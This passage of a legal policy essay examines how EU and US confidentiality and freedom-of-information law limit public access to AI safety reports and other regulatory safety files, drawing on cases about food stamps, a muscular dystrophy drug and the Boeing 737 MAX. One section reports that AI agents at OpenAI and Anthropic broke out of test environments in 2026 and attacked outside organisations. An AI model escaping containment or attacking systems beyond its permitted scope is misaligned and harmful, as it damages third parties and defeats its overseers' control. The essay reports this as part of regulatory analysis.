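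A more open company might draft a summary that includes the numbers and then remove them, saying they would reveal a weakness to attackers or help a competitor judge its safeguards. Security is a good reason to withhold the exact wording of the 30 prompts that worked, but the failure count would not tell an attacker how to beat the safeguards.

### What the confidentiality rules protect

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 apply to information that authorities obtain under Article 53, including trade secrets. According to *Article 78*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

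Article 78 makes an exception for cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. A whistleblower who exposed a falsified test result might rely on this exception, but it does not require the AI Office to publish anything.

An article in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because regulators can disclose information only where "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access just by asserting confidentiality. The article misreads the Act on disclosure, since "strictly necessary" limits what authorities may request, not what they may disclose. Its concern about companies blocking access is fair for any regime in which nobody checks confidentiality claims.

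Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to check companies' confidentiality claims, at least in cases that could end in a fine. Under the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can make a company justify each claim, supply a redacted version of its documents and briefly describe every item removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the documents as containing no secrets. It can also disclose information a company calls confidential if it finds that the information is not secret or that there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company then has a week to object.

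These powers over redactions are stronger than California's under SB 53. But they apply only once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, and their main purpose is to let the accused company see the evidence against it. The public has no right to the case file under these rules.

### Could a journalist request the full report?

A journalist could instead use Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. It gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents that the Commission holds, including those from companies, so it would cover a model report sent to the AI Office.

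The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exception for public security has no public interest test, so the Commission could withhold instructions for making a pathogen however strong the case for publication. If only part of a document is exempt, the Commission must normally release the rest.

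As written, the regulation could allow a journalist to obtain the figures of 30 failures and 400 tests even if it protected the test method. The Commission would normally consult the company first. To refuse, it would have to explain how releasing the two numbers could specifically harm the company, and the risk would have to be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. If refused, the journalist could ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

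The greatest obstacle might be a general presumption of confidentiality. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could presume that releasing documents from a cartel investigation would harm the companies' commercial interests and the investigation. The Commission did not have to examine each document or release the harmless parts of documents covered by the presumption. It could argue that Article 78 justifies similar treatment for model reports, especially during formal proceedings. But a routine safety report is not evidence in a cartel case, and EU courts have rejected drug companies' claims that a general presumption protects their trial reports.

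If the commercial exception applied, the journalist would need a specific reason for disclosure, because EU courts have generally not accepted a broad appeal to transparency. Evidence that a model on sale had a dangerous flaw missing from its public summary would be a much stronger reason, but the journalist might need the full report to find that evidence. EU law partly avoids this problem for pollution because it treats the public interest in information about emissions as overriding commercial interests, except in investigations. It has no equivalent rule for AI safety tests.

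### What the Commission knows about the 2026 hacks

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. According to a Commission official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, both companies had reported the incidents to the Commission before they became public. The regulator thus had an early warning, even though its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

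Later that month, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). It did not name the companies, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes, so the public could not tell which developers had to answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the hacks. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The public therefore knows the broad subjects of the inquiry but not what was missing from the first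 documents.

By early December, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it had asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission may now know whether any were affected, and European businesses would presumably want that information too. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

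The Commission's access to information may also be limited. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. If it does not, companies might be able to resist some of the Commission's questions about the period when a dangerous ability first appeared.

### Does confidentiality produce better reports?

The Act justifies secrecy, in the European Commission's *Recital 167*, as a way to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" among EU and national authorities. The code gives some support to an argument the recital does not make, that secrecy makes companies more forthcoming. It calls for information that few companies would willingly publish, such as new techniques that make training more efficient and forecasts of when their models will become more dangerous. If every model report were published, companies would probably have fought these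 requirements harder or answered them more vaguely.

Fines, as well as trust, give companies a reason to file accurate reports. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of annual turnover, and Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that a misleading answer or a refusal to provide information is punishable in itself. Confidentiality probably matters more for what companies volunteer. The summer's hacks are mixed evidence for this, since both developers told the Commission about them early but then supplied documents that it considered inadequate.

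The main objection is that the public cannot check the regulator. If the AI Office accepted a weak explanation of the 30 failures because it had too few experts to examine them, outsiders would see only the company's statement that the risk was acceptable. Before the August powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people, but they have to monitor companies around the world.

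Political pressure could also affect the Commission's decisions. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law. If the Commission were lenient with an American developer to avoid a trade dispute, the confidentiality rules would make this hard to detect. The independent experts on its scientific panel might notice, but the Commission says they have signed confidentiality declarations.

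The Commission could reduce this problem without publishing full reports. Article 78 protects secrets, but it does not appear to stop the Commission from giving its own view of a public summary or saying how many model reports it has sent back for better evidence. Neither would require it to reveal how a company tests its models.

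## The Argus Leader ruling and the wider meaning of "confidential"

FOIA covers documents that companies have given to US federal agencies, so a journalist could use it to request an AI safety report that a company had filed with one. Whether the agency released the report would probably depend on Exemption 4, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. In 2019 the Supreme Court gave "confidential" a wider meaning, which made this exemption much easier to use.

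### From request to lawsuit

When someone requests a document that came from a company, the agency usually tells the company and lets it object. The agency then decides what to release. If it overrules the objection, the company can sue to keep the document secret (a "reverse-FOIA" suit). If the agency refuses the request, the requester can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

In court the agency has to justify each refusal, normally with sworn statements and a Vaughn index, a list that describes every withheld or redacted record and gives the reason for withholding it. Larsen (2026) explains in *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* that courts presume the sworn statements are made in good faith and only "sparingly" read the disputed documents. A judge therefore often rules on a redaction from the agency's description, without seeing the text beneath it.

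To withhold information that is not a trade secret, the agency must show that the information is commercial or financial, that it came from a "person" outside the federal government, and that it is confidential or legally privileged. The agency must also release the parts of a record that can reasonably be separated from the exempt parts (segregability). Under the foreseeable-harm requirement, which Congress added in 2016, an agency may use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure.

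### The test before 2019

FOIA does not define "confidential". In 1974 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, set a test in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*. Information was confidential if releasing it was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or to substantially harm the competitive position of the company that provided it. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, courts later added a third ground, for information whose release would make a government programme less effective.

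*Critical Mass*, the 1992 case about nuclear safety reports, limited this test to information that companies were required to provide. If a company had volunteered the information, the agency only had to show that the company did not customarily release it. Requesters so had a better chance of getting compulsory safety reports than voluntary ones.

### Food stamp sales in South Dakota

The Supreme Court case began when a newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) for the name and address of every store that accepted food stamps, and the amount each store redeemed annually from 2005 to 2010. USDA released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts.

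A federal judge held a two-day trial on whether releasing the amounts would cause substantial competitive harm. USDA's witnesses said grocers use computer models to choose store locations, and these models work much better with a rival's real sales than with estimates. A competitor could also use a store's food stamp sales to work out its total sales. The newspaper did not dispute that stores kept the figures private, but argued that any harm would be small. The judge found that disclosure might cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered USDA to release the figures.

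USDA did not appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, took over the case, lost in the appeals court and won in the Supreme Court. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the majority that "confidential" had its ordinary meaning of private or secret, and that the harm test had no basis in the statute.

Relying on dictionaries from the 1960s, the Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner must always keep the information private, but the Court did not decide whether the assurance is also necessary, because USDA had long promised to keep the stores' figures private.

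Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, dissented in part. They would have dropped the requirement that competitive harm be "substantial" but still required an agency to show some harm. The Department of Justice guide to FOIA quotes Breyer's warning that the act "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". Gorsuch replied that neither side had asked for this rule and that Breyer's argument was really about policy. The rule might not have helped the newspaper, since the trial judge had found that some harm was possible. It would have mattered more for information that a company keeps private even though releasing it would do the company no harm.

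### One AI filing under both tests

Suppose a federal agency requires a developer to file the evaluation from the earlier example, in which a model's safeguards failed in 30 of 400 tests. The filing contains those two numbers, the exact prompts and the scoring method. The agency promises to keep the filing private, and a journalist requests a copy.

The agency would first ask whether any of it is a trade secret. FOIA's narrow definition covers secrets used in making a product, so the scoring method might qualify if the developer also used it to train the model. The two numbers almost certainly would not qualify, because they describe how the finished model performed.

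The exemption also depends on where the information came from. The developer ran these tests, so it counts as a "person" that provided the results. The exemption might not apply if the agency's staff had tested the model themselves. In a 1969 case about hearing aids, a court held that the government's own test data fell outside the exemption because only the hearing aids had come from outside the government. But a later court applied the exemption to notes that government inspectors had made about raisins at a company's plant. If an agency tested a model on the developer's own servers, a court might rule either way.

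The numbers would probably count as commercial. The D.C. Circuit has treated safety data about medical devices as commercial because manufacturers need the data to get their products approved for sale.

The 2019 ruling first matters at the next step, when the agency has to show that the numbers are confidential. Under *National Parks*, it would have needed to show that releasing them was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain. The second ground is weak for a compulsory filing, though the agency could argue that developers would run fewer tests. As for competitive harm, a rival would learn little from a 7.5% failure rate about how to build a better model. A judge might well have ordered the agency to release the two numbers and let it withhold the prompts and scoring method.

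Under *Argus Leader*, the agency would instead ask how the developer treats its failure counts. The guide lists evidence that courts accept, such as restricted access, confidentiality agreements and markings on documents. If the developer had taken such precautions and did not normally publish its failure counts, the two numbers would be confidential, even if a rival could not use them.

The D.C. Circuit had applied much the same test to voluntarily submitted information since 1992. The ruling therefore made the most difference to mandated disclosure, where requesters had previously benefited from the harm test.

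The agency would still have to meet the foreseeable-harm requirement, and courts disagree about what counts as harm. A federal court in northern California has held that the loss of privacy is itself the harm, which leaves the requirement with almost no effect. Other courts require the agency to show harm to the company's commercial interests, as a federal appeals court did in *Seife v. FDA*, a dispute over a drug for muscular dystrophy.

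Finally, the agency would have to separate out and release anything that was not exempt. The journalist might receive most of the pages, including a general description of the evaluation, but not the two numbers. Without them, the released version would fail the same-conclusion test.

The new test also gives developers a reason not to start publishing results. A company that has never published failure counts can argue that it customarily keeps them private, but it could hardly argue that after publishing them for three models in a row.

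### Bad publicity and the meaning of "commercial"

Since 2019, requesters have had more success disputing whether information is commercial. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked the federal Bureau of Prisons for records about its purchases of pentobarbital, the drug it used to execute 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021. The bureau withheld the names of its suppliers and testing laboratories, and contract terms that might identify them, such as prices, drug concentrations and expiry dates. It argued that opponents of the death penalty would harass these companies and damage their business.

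In *CREW v. DOJ* (Pillard, 2023), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. The court held that information must be commercial "in and of itself", so the bureau could not rely only on the financial consequences of releasing it. Otherwise, an agency and a contractor could hide almost anything by agreeing to keep it secret and predicting a public outcry. The court sent the case back so that the government could offer better evidence, and did not order the bureau to release the names.

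For someone seeking an AI company's safety results, the ruling is less helpful than it first appears. The opinion gives medical device safety data and reports of problems at nuclear plants as examples of commercial information. A developer could probably call its failure count commercial because the number describes its product, though embarrassment alone would not be enough.

CREW eventually lost on the names as well. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2024), Judge Dabney Friedrich of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reasoned that a contractor's name in a government contract is commercial because it reveals a sale. She also let the government withhold the contract terms, because someone could narrow down the supplier by comparing delivery dates with a public list of fewer than 80 pharmacies. Although the risk of harassment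 had not been enough to make the names commercial, she found that it met the foreseeable-harm requirement.

The lawsuit still produced some records. During the appeal, the government discovered that seven documents it had withheld in full were already public with light redactions. It later released parts of seven more. Because of these late releases, Friedrich ordered the government to give her 16 disputed records to read privately. *DOJ pays fees after wining Exemption 4 case* (Blutstein, 2024) cites a report that the government paid $65,266 in legal fees and expenses to settle the case.

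Requesters won a clearer victory in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose territory includes California. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, had requested reports from 2016 to 2020 on the sex and ethnicity of federal contractors' employees. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Orders Release of Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports*, the Labor Department notified contractors in the government's official journal and let them object, then posted some of the reports online and withheld others.

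Johnstone (2025), writing for the court in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, ruled that the withheld reports were not commercial. Courthouse News quotes him as writing that information can be commercial if it "was made to be bought and sold", and the department did not claim that these reports were made for sale. In February 2026, a lower court set release dates for that month. But the Kullman Firm's *Ninth Circuit Affirms That FOIA Exemption 4 for Confidential Commercial Information Does Not Shield Federal Contractors* notes that the lower court had not decided what to do about 621 organisations that the department did not consider federal contractors.

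Developers who test their own models don't make those safety evaluations to sell them either. But a failure rate is more closely related to a company's product than the make-up of its workforce is, so an AI company would have a better argument than these employers did.

### What two courts released and withheld in 2026

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned electricity company. The Energy and Policy Institute, another watchdog group, suspected TVA of paying for lobbying and lawsuits through two industry groups coordinated by the law firm McGuireWoods. The institute also requested an insurance policy it thought would reveal how risky TVA considered its coal plants. In May 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, divided the disputed information as follows.

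| Information | Ruling under Exemption 4 |
|---|---|
| 37 email updates on climate regulation and lawsuits | Exempt, because the law firm sells this advice |
| One group's budget, dues and recruitment material | Exempt, as details of the firm's services |
| Names of potential members of that group | Exempt for companies that never joined, but not for current members named on its website |
| Emails about scheduling a meeting, contacting members and choosing a name | Not exempt, because TVA had not explained how their release would do harm |
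| Insurance terms, including the dates of coverage and the plants covered | Exempt, because they could reveal how the insurer assesses risk |
| Name of the insurer's negotiator | Not exempt, because it is not commercial |

The ruling on the insurance policy matters most for safety evidence. The institute wanted the policy because it might contain a judgement about risk, and the court protected it for much the same reason. Although the policy had expired and the insurer seemed to have no meaningful competition, Larsen found foreseeable harm because the details could make it cheaper for a future competitor to enter the market. An AI developer could make a similar argument about almost any detailed risk assessment.

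The case is also evidence that an agency may check a company's claims poorly before a lawsuit. TVA twice refused to release 166 documents, then released them during the litigation, mostly because McGuireWoods had dropped its objections. Nearly all were public documents attached to emails. When the judges asked why the negotiator's name was commercial, TVA's lawyer could say only that "the submitter said it was confidential commercial information". The court pointed out that TVA had the authority to reject such claims.

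In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington ruled in a lawsuit over the records behind a climate claim for beef. Tyson Foods had launched Brazen Beef in 2023, saying that its production emitted at least 10% less greenhouse gas than that of conventional beef. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of USDA, approved a "climate friendly" label. When the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, requested the records behind the claim, FSIS released 106 pages with redactions. After the group sued, FSIS found about 215 more relevant pages, and later another 58.

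By the end, the dispute concerned redactions in only two documents, one explaining how Tyson calculated its emissions and the other containing a table of where they arose. Judge Amit Mehta let FSIS withhold both the method and the table, according to LAW.co's copy of the opinion, *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). He classed them as trade secrets and, in the alternative, as confidential commercial information. Although the agency had released most of the pages, a shopper who read the 10% claim could not check the calculation behind it.

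Mehta distinguished Tyson's material from "post-production data about the product's efficacy or safety", which would not be a trade secret. This supports the view that an AI model's failure count is not a trade secret. But he accepted a Tyson executive's argument that Brazen Beef would not exist without the accounting method, because the beef needed it to carry its label. A developer could make the same argument about a safety test that decides whether a model is ready for release.

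The Environmental Working Group had already seen the unredacted documents in a separate consumer protection case against Tyson, but had to give them up under a court confidentiality order. To settle that case, Tyson agreed that for five years it would not claim lower emissions for its "climate-smart" beef unless experts had substantiated the claim. The settlement does not prove that the 10% figure was wrong, and the people best placed to compare the public version with the full one were presumably not free to say what they had found.

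### Plain text and secrecy by habit

Defenders of *Argus Leader* have a strong textual argument, since Exemption 4 does not mention competitive harm. The *National Parks* court took that idea largely from testimony given years earlier on a different bill, which never became law. The committee reports on FOIA itself described information that a company "would customarily not" release, and gave sales statistics as an example. After *Critical Mass*, "confidential" also had one meaning for compulsory filings and another for voluntary ones.

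The practical argument for the ruling is that companies rely on promises of secrecy. Stores chose to join the food stamp programme and gave USDA their figures on the understanding that it would not publish them. If a court could later override that promise because the harm from disclosure was not "substantial", companies might be less willing to cooperate. This argument is good when companies can refuse to join a programme, but weaker when safety reports are compulsory.

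Critics mainly object that the new test depends on a company's own habits. Most companies keep bad test results private, so proof that a developer does so doesn't show whether it has a good reason. The agency can strengthen a company's confidentiality claim by promising secrecy, which may also suit officials who want to avoid outside scrutiny of their decisions. The foreseeable-harm requirement partly addresses this objection, but the TVA case suggests that a court may accept a fairly remote harm.

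The reported cases can't show how much information the public has lost since 2019. People sue over only some refusals, probably those they think they can win, so the rulings don't reveal how often agencies accept companies' confidentiality claims.

An agency can avoid much of the problem by telling companies in advance that it will publish their information. The Department of Justice advised in 2019 that such notice causes the information to lose its confidential character. Several courts have since agreed, and one treated the Labor Department's stated plan to post information online as decisive. A federal agency could therefore announce, before collecting AI evaluations, that it would publish the number of tests and failures but keep the prompts private.

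Once an agency has promised secrecy, changing course would be much harder. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, forbids officials to disclose many kinds of business information without legal authority. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covered everything within Exemption 4. The Department of Justice guide notes that the Act and the exemption may no longer match now that the exemption is wider. Until the courts decide, an official who has promised to keep a failure count secret might risk prosecution by releasing it.

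## Two safety files in court: a muscular dystrophy drug and the Boeing 737 MAX

In two lawsuits decided after *Argus Leader*, requesters sought the evidence that a regulator had used to approve a product, and both lost. A journalist wanted the trial records of a drug for a fatal childhood disease. A passengers' group wanted the engineering documents that the US aviation regulator had relied on when it let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again after two crashes.

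### Twelve patients and a disputed approval

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about 9,000 to 12,000 boys and young men in the United States. Their muscles waste away because they lack dystrophin, a protein that strengthens muscle fibres. Sarepta Therapeutics developed the drug eteplirsen for the roughly 13% of patients with a particular kind of mutation. The drug makes cells skip a section of the dystrophin gene so they can produce a shorter but working form of the protein.

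Sarepta tested eteplirsen in two studies of the same twelve patients. The first lasted 28 weeks and compared the drug with a placebo. In the longer follow-up study, every patient received the drug. Sarepta measured dystrophin in muscle samples and used a six-minute walking test to see whether patients benefited.

According to *Seife v. FDA* (Chin, 2022), reviewers from five offices and divisions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously recommended against approving the drug because of deficiencies in the studies. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overrode them. One of the reviewers appealed to the FDA commissioner, who upheld Woodcock's decision, and the agency approved the drug in September 2016.

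Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, requested the records that December and sued in May 2017. By the end of the year the FDA had given him about 45,000 pages, some with redactions.

### What Sarepta removed

Sarepta proposed the redactions to its own studies. According to Furman (2020) in *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration et al*, the FDA rejected a few and accepted the rest on the company's word that disclosure would cause competitive harm. Before that opinion, Judge Jesse Furman had found the redactions "riddled with errors" and ordered Sarepta to check that it had not removed anything already public. The second check led to the release of more text.

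The remaining dispute was over four kinds of information in the clinical study reports, which Sarepta had written for the FDA as full accounts of the trials.

| Redacted information | Sarepta's reason for secrecy | What an outsider might have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Study procedures, such as dosing methods and the timing of tests | Rivals could copy or adapt the study design | Whether the trial was a fair test of the drug |
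| Study results, including statistical tables | Rivals could build a comparison dataset without paying for one | Whether the data supported the claimed benefit |
| Exploratory endpoints, which are extra measurements outside the main tests of benefit | Rivals could predict Sarepta's future research | Whether other measurements agreed with the main ones |
| Adverse events (medical problems during the trial) classed as unrelated to the drug | Rivals could learn from Sarepta's analysis of them | Whether the drug might have caused them after all |

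The adverse events were the most direct safety evidence. Whether a drug caused a patient's illness is often a matter of judgement. In a trial of twelve patients, if a company wrongly classed one patient's serious illness as unrelated to the drug, the reported rate of that side effect could fall from 8% to zero. Zero cases among twelve patients would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 22%. There is no evidence that Sarepta misclassified any events, but a reader would need their descriptions to check.

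### Which harm counts

On appeal, Seife accepted that Exemption 4 covered the redacted text. His case therefore depended on the foreseeable-harm requirement, which applies to requests made after 30 June 2016. Under this requirement, the FDA could withhold the text only if it foresaw harm to an interest that Exemption 4 protects, or if another law forbade disclosure. Congress added the requirement because it was concerned that agencies were using exemptions even where disclosure would do no harm.

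The statute does not define that interest, and trial courts had interpreted it in two ways. A federal court in Washington said it meant the company's economic or business interests, and required the agency to show genuine harm to them that would also discourage others from submitting similar information. The FDA and Sarepta preferred a northern California court's reading, which counts the loss of confidentiality itself as the harm. On that reading the requirement adds nothing, because publishing confidential information always ends its confidentiality.

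The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected that reading. Writing for the court, Chin reasoned that Exemption 4 protects only confidential commercial or financial information from an outside person, so the relevant harm must be to that person's commercial or financial interests. He also reasoned that Congress meant the requirement to place an additional burden on agencies. *Argus Leader* did not settle the question, because the newspaper had made its request before the 2016 law took effect.

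The court also rejected Seife's stricter proposal, which would have measured harm by how much value the information itself lost. The court's test did not require the FDA to show that other companies would become less willing to submit information.

### Why Seife still lost

Sarepta's chief of staff said competitors could use the withheld information to design trials of similar drugs, run direct comparisons with eteplirsen or anticipate the company's next research. Several companies were already developing treatments for the disease.

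Seife's main expert on this point was Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who headed a consumer group. Lurie wrote that the study results had "small incremental value to competitors". He presumably meant that the harm would be slight, but the court treated this as conceding some harm. It held that Seife had disputed only the degree of harm, and that a benefit to Sarepta's competitors would necessarily hurt Sarepta.

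Lurie's concession might have mattered more under the test that *Argus Leader* abolished, which required *substantial* competitive harm. But Seife could well have lost under that test too, because Furman found that release would cause Sarepta substantial competitive harm.

The ruling requires commercial harm but leaves open whether, for other safety records, a competitor must be able to use the information. An agency that wanted to withhold the 30 failures in 400 tests in the earlier AI example could not rely only on the developer having kept the numbers secret, but it might argue that customers would buy from someone else if they knew the failure rate. If courts accepted lost sales as the relevant harm, a company would have the strongest case for hiding its worst results.

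Seife also argued that the public needed the data to judge a controversial approval. Furman agreed that disclosure would "undoubtedly help" people assess whether the FDA had followed the law, and the appeals court called the dispute within the agency "concerning". But FOIA has no exception for cases in which disclosure would serve public health. Once the agency had proved that the exemption applied and that disclosure would cause harm, neither court could weigh the value of the evidence to doctors and patients against Sarepta's interests.

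Similar information was already public, but that did not help Seife either. He pointed out that Sarepta had applied for approval in Europe, where the regulator publishes trial data. Furman required proof that the public information was identical to what the FDA had withheld.

Furman did not apply the harm test to the study procedures because he treated their disclosure as prohibited by law. FDA regulations forbid the agency to release material it has accepted as confidential commercial information. The Second Circuit did not have to decide whether he was right. If other courts follow him, an agency that collects AI safety reports could avoid having to show harm by adopting a similar regulation.

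### What 45,000 pages can hide

When the Second Circuit acknowledged the dispute within the FDA, it noted that Seife had already received over 45,000 pages. The page count is a poor measure of how much useful evidence he got. Each study report had a main text of about 100 pages and thousands of pages of attachments. Blacking out both main texts completely, which the FDA did not do, would have removed only about 0.4% of the pages.

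Most of the other pages could have been valuable, and neither ruling gives the share of the studies' text that the FDA removed.

The FDA accepted all but a few of Sarepta's proposed redactions, and the courts upheld every one still in dispute at the end. But Sarepta later had to correct some of the redactions the FDA had accepted. Seife could look for such mistakes by comparing the released pages with public sources, but he had no similar way to spot a redaction that covered harmless but unpublished text.

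The same-conclusion test is unusually hard to apply here because people inside the FDA who had access to the full evidence disagreed. An outsider could learn that the review teams thought the studies were inadequate, and might reasonably share their doubts about a trial of twelve patients. But deciding whether Woodcock or the reviewers had interpreted the data correctly would probably require the procedures and results that the FDA withheld, so the public version fails the test on that question.

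### The 737 MAX documents

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia five months later, killing 157. In both accidents, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

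The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. Boeing changed the software, and the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

The public had reason to want more than Boeing's assurances. *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel, 2023) recounts that Boeing told the regulator MCAS could activate only in an extreme manoeuvre. A Boeing employee learned that it could also activate at ordinary flying speeds, but the company did not correct the record, and pilots' manuals did not mention the system.

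FlyersRights, which represents airline passengers, requested records of the design changes in October 2019. The FAA's first search found 49,000 pages. FlyersRights then limited its request to the documents the agency would rely on to decide whether to lift the grounding, which came to 86 records totalling 9,443 pages. Boeing objected to releasing information from 76 of the records.

The FAA's final index listed 108 documents. According to *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. et al v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Kollar-Kotelly, 2021), the agency released five in full and 22 with only the names of junior Boeing staff removed. It redacted 38 and withheld 37 completely, mainly under Exemption 4. These categories add up to 102, and the ruling does not explain the other six. In the last batches it sent to FlyersRights, the agency redacted almost everything except cover memos and transmittal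 letters.

### Promises of transparency

FlyersRights accepted that Boeing normally kept this information private, but argued that the company could not have expected secrecy this time because the head of the FAA had promised Congress "transparency" and "open and honest communication". Boeing's chief executive had also promised "the most open book the world has ever seen on this subject".

The FAA agreed that a company loses confidentiality if the government tells it in advance that the information will be published. But the D.C. Circuit held that this notice must be explicit. The officials had promised openness in general, not the release of these particular documents, and a general promise could not override a standing FAA order that forbade staff to give out a manufacturer's proprietary data without its written permission.

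The decision is defensible, since Boeing should know which documents an agency plans to publish before handing them over. It also means public statements about transparency are of little use to a later requester.

### The regulator's own comments

Exemption 4 protects information from outside the government, so FlyersRights argued that it could not cover the FAA's own comments. Four documents contained such comments. The FAA released eight pages from two of them with redactions and withheld all 79 pages of the other two.

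FlyersRights wanted the court to protect the FAA's comments only if they repeated, slightly modified or summarised Boeing's information. Under that rule, the FAA would have had to release its own analysis. Tatel found no basis for this distinction in the statute and asked instead whether a reader could learn Boeing's confidential information from the comments. The FAA had sworn that readers could, and the court accepted this.

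The opinion says that an agency will often be able to release part of its comments. But good technical criticism tends to be specific. A comment that Boeing had tested a sensor failure at only one airspeed would reveal something about Boeing's test plan, whereas just calling the tests inadequate would reveal almost nothing. The FAA could therefore most easily release its vaguest comments, which would be the least useful for judging how well the agency had done its job.

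### Is a private test method law?

Aircraft manufacturers must show that they comply with each safety rule, which they can do through tests, calculations or other analysis. The FAA calls the chosen approach a "means of compliance". It publishes some methods it has already accepted, but a manufacturer can also develop its own, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX.

FlyersRights argued that these methods were part of the FAA's binding law. American courts do not let agencies develop "secret law", meaning rules they apply without publishing. If the FAA accepted a particular test as proof that an aircraft met a safety rule, the test arguably determined what the rule required in practice.

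The D.C. Circuit disagreed. No court had ever used the secret-law doctrine to limit Exemption 4, and the judges did not decide whether a court could. Boeing's methods were not law in any case, because they applied only to the 737 MAX and the FAA did not have to accept them from anyone else.

This is probably right legally, since Boeing's methods didn't bind anyone outside the company. But safety rules are often general, and Boeing's methods determined how much evidence was enough to meet them. Passengers can read the rule that a failure must not prevent safe flight, but they can't read the full method Boeing used to prove that it met the rule.

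### A table of contents as a roadmap

Finally, FlyersRights argued that the FAA could have released more of each document. An agency has to separate out any text that is not exempt, but courts presume that it has done so. The requester must offer some evidence to overcome this presumption, which is hard to do without seeing the withheld pages.

The FAA said its staff had reviewed every contested document line by line, and that releasing more would have produced only isolated sentences or parts of sentences that were "entirely meaningless" without their context. A Boeing paralegal said that almost all the text was confidential, and that even the tables of contents gave "a roadmap to the methods, logic, and techniques" behind the company's certification work.

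The D.C. Circuit accepted this evidence. Tatel noted that the FAA had released some of its comments in redacted form, and took this as a sign that the agency could tell exempt comments from others. The FAA had also disagreed with some of Boeing's objections, which Boeing then withdrew.

Boeing's roadmap argument is plausible, because Airbus also has to certify its aircraft and a detailed list of analyses could save it some work. An outside engineer could also have used the list to improve safety by looking for missing tests. FOIA did not require the court to decide which of these uses was more important. The outcome in *Seife* is another reason to doubt the presumption in the agency's favour, because the FDA had accepted redactions that Sarepta later had to correct.

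### What the FAA told the public

In October 2020, Representatives DeFazio and Larsen (2020) urged the FAA to publish all the documents behind its decision on the 737 MAX, including the safety assessments and assumptions about how pilots would respond. The FAA (2020) instead published a long summary of its review the following month.

The summary was more informative than many corporate safety reports. It identified seven safety issues and explained how Boeing had dealt with each. For example, MCAS now compares two sensors and ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and a new limit ensures that pilots can still control the aircraft with the control column alone. Boeing also revised the pilots' emergency checklists and rerouted wiring in 12 areas after a review found that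 the wiring broke a separation rule.

A document in the Senate Commerce Committee's files, *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, uses the summary to divide the original aircraft's design problems into three that concerned only MCAS and three others. A reader might also notice that the cockpit warning about disagreeing sensors appears only when they differ by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds, while MCAS would already have stopped using the reading at a difference of 8 degrees. There may be a good reason for the two thresholds, and a separate light comes on when the software disables MCAS, but an outsider who has the numbers can at least ask why the thresholds differ.

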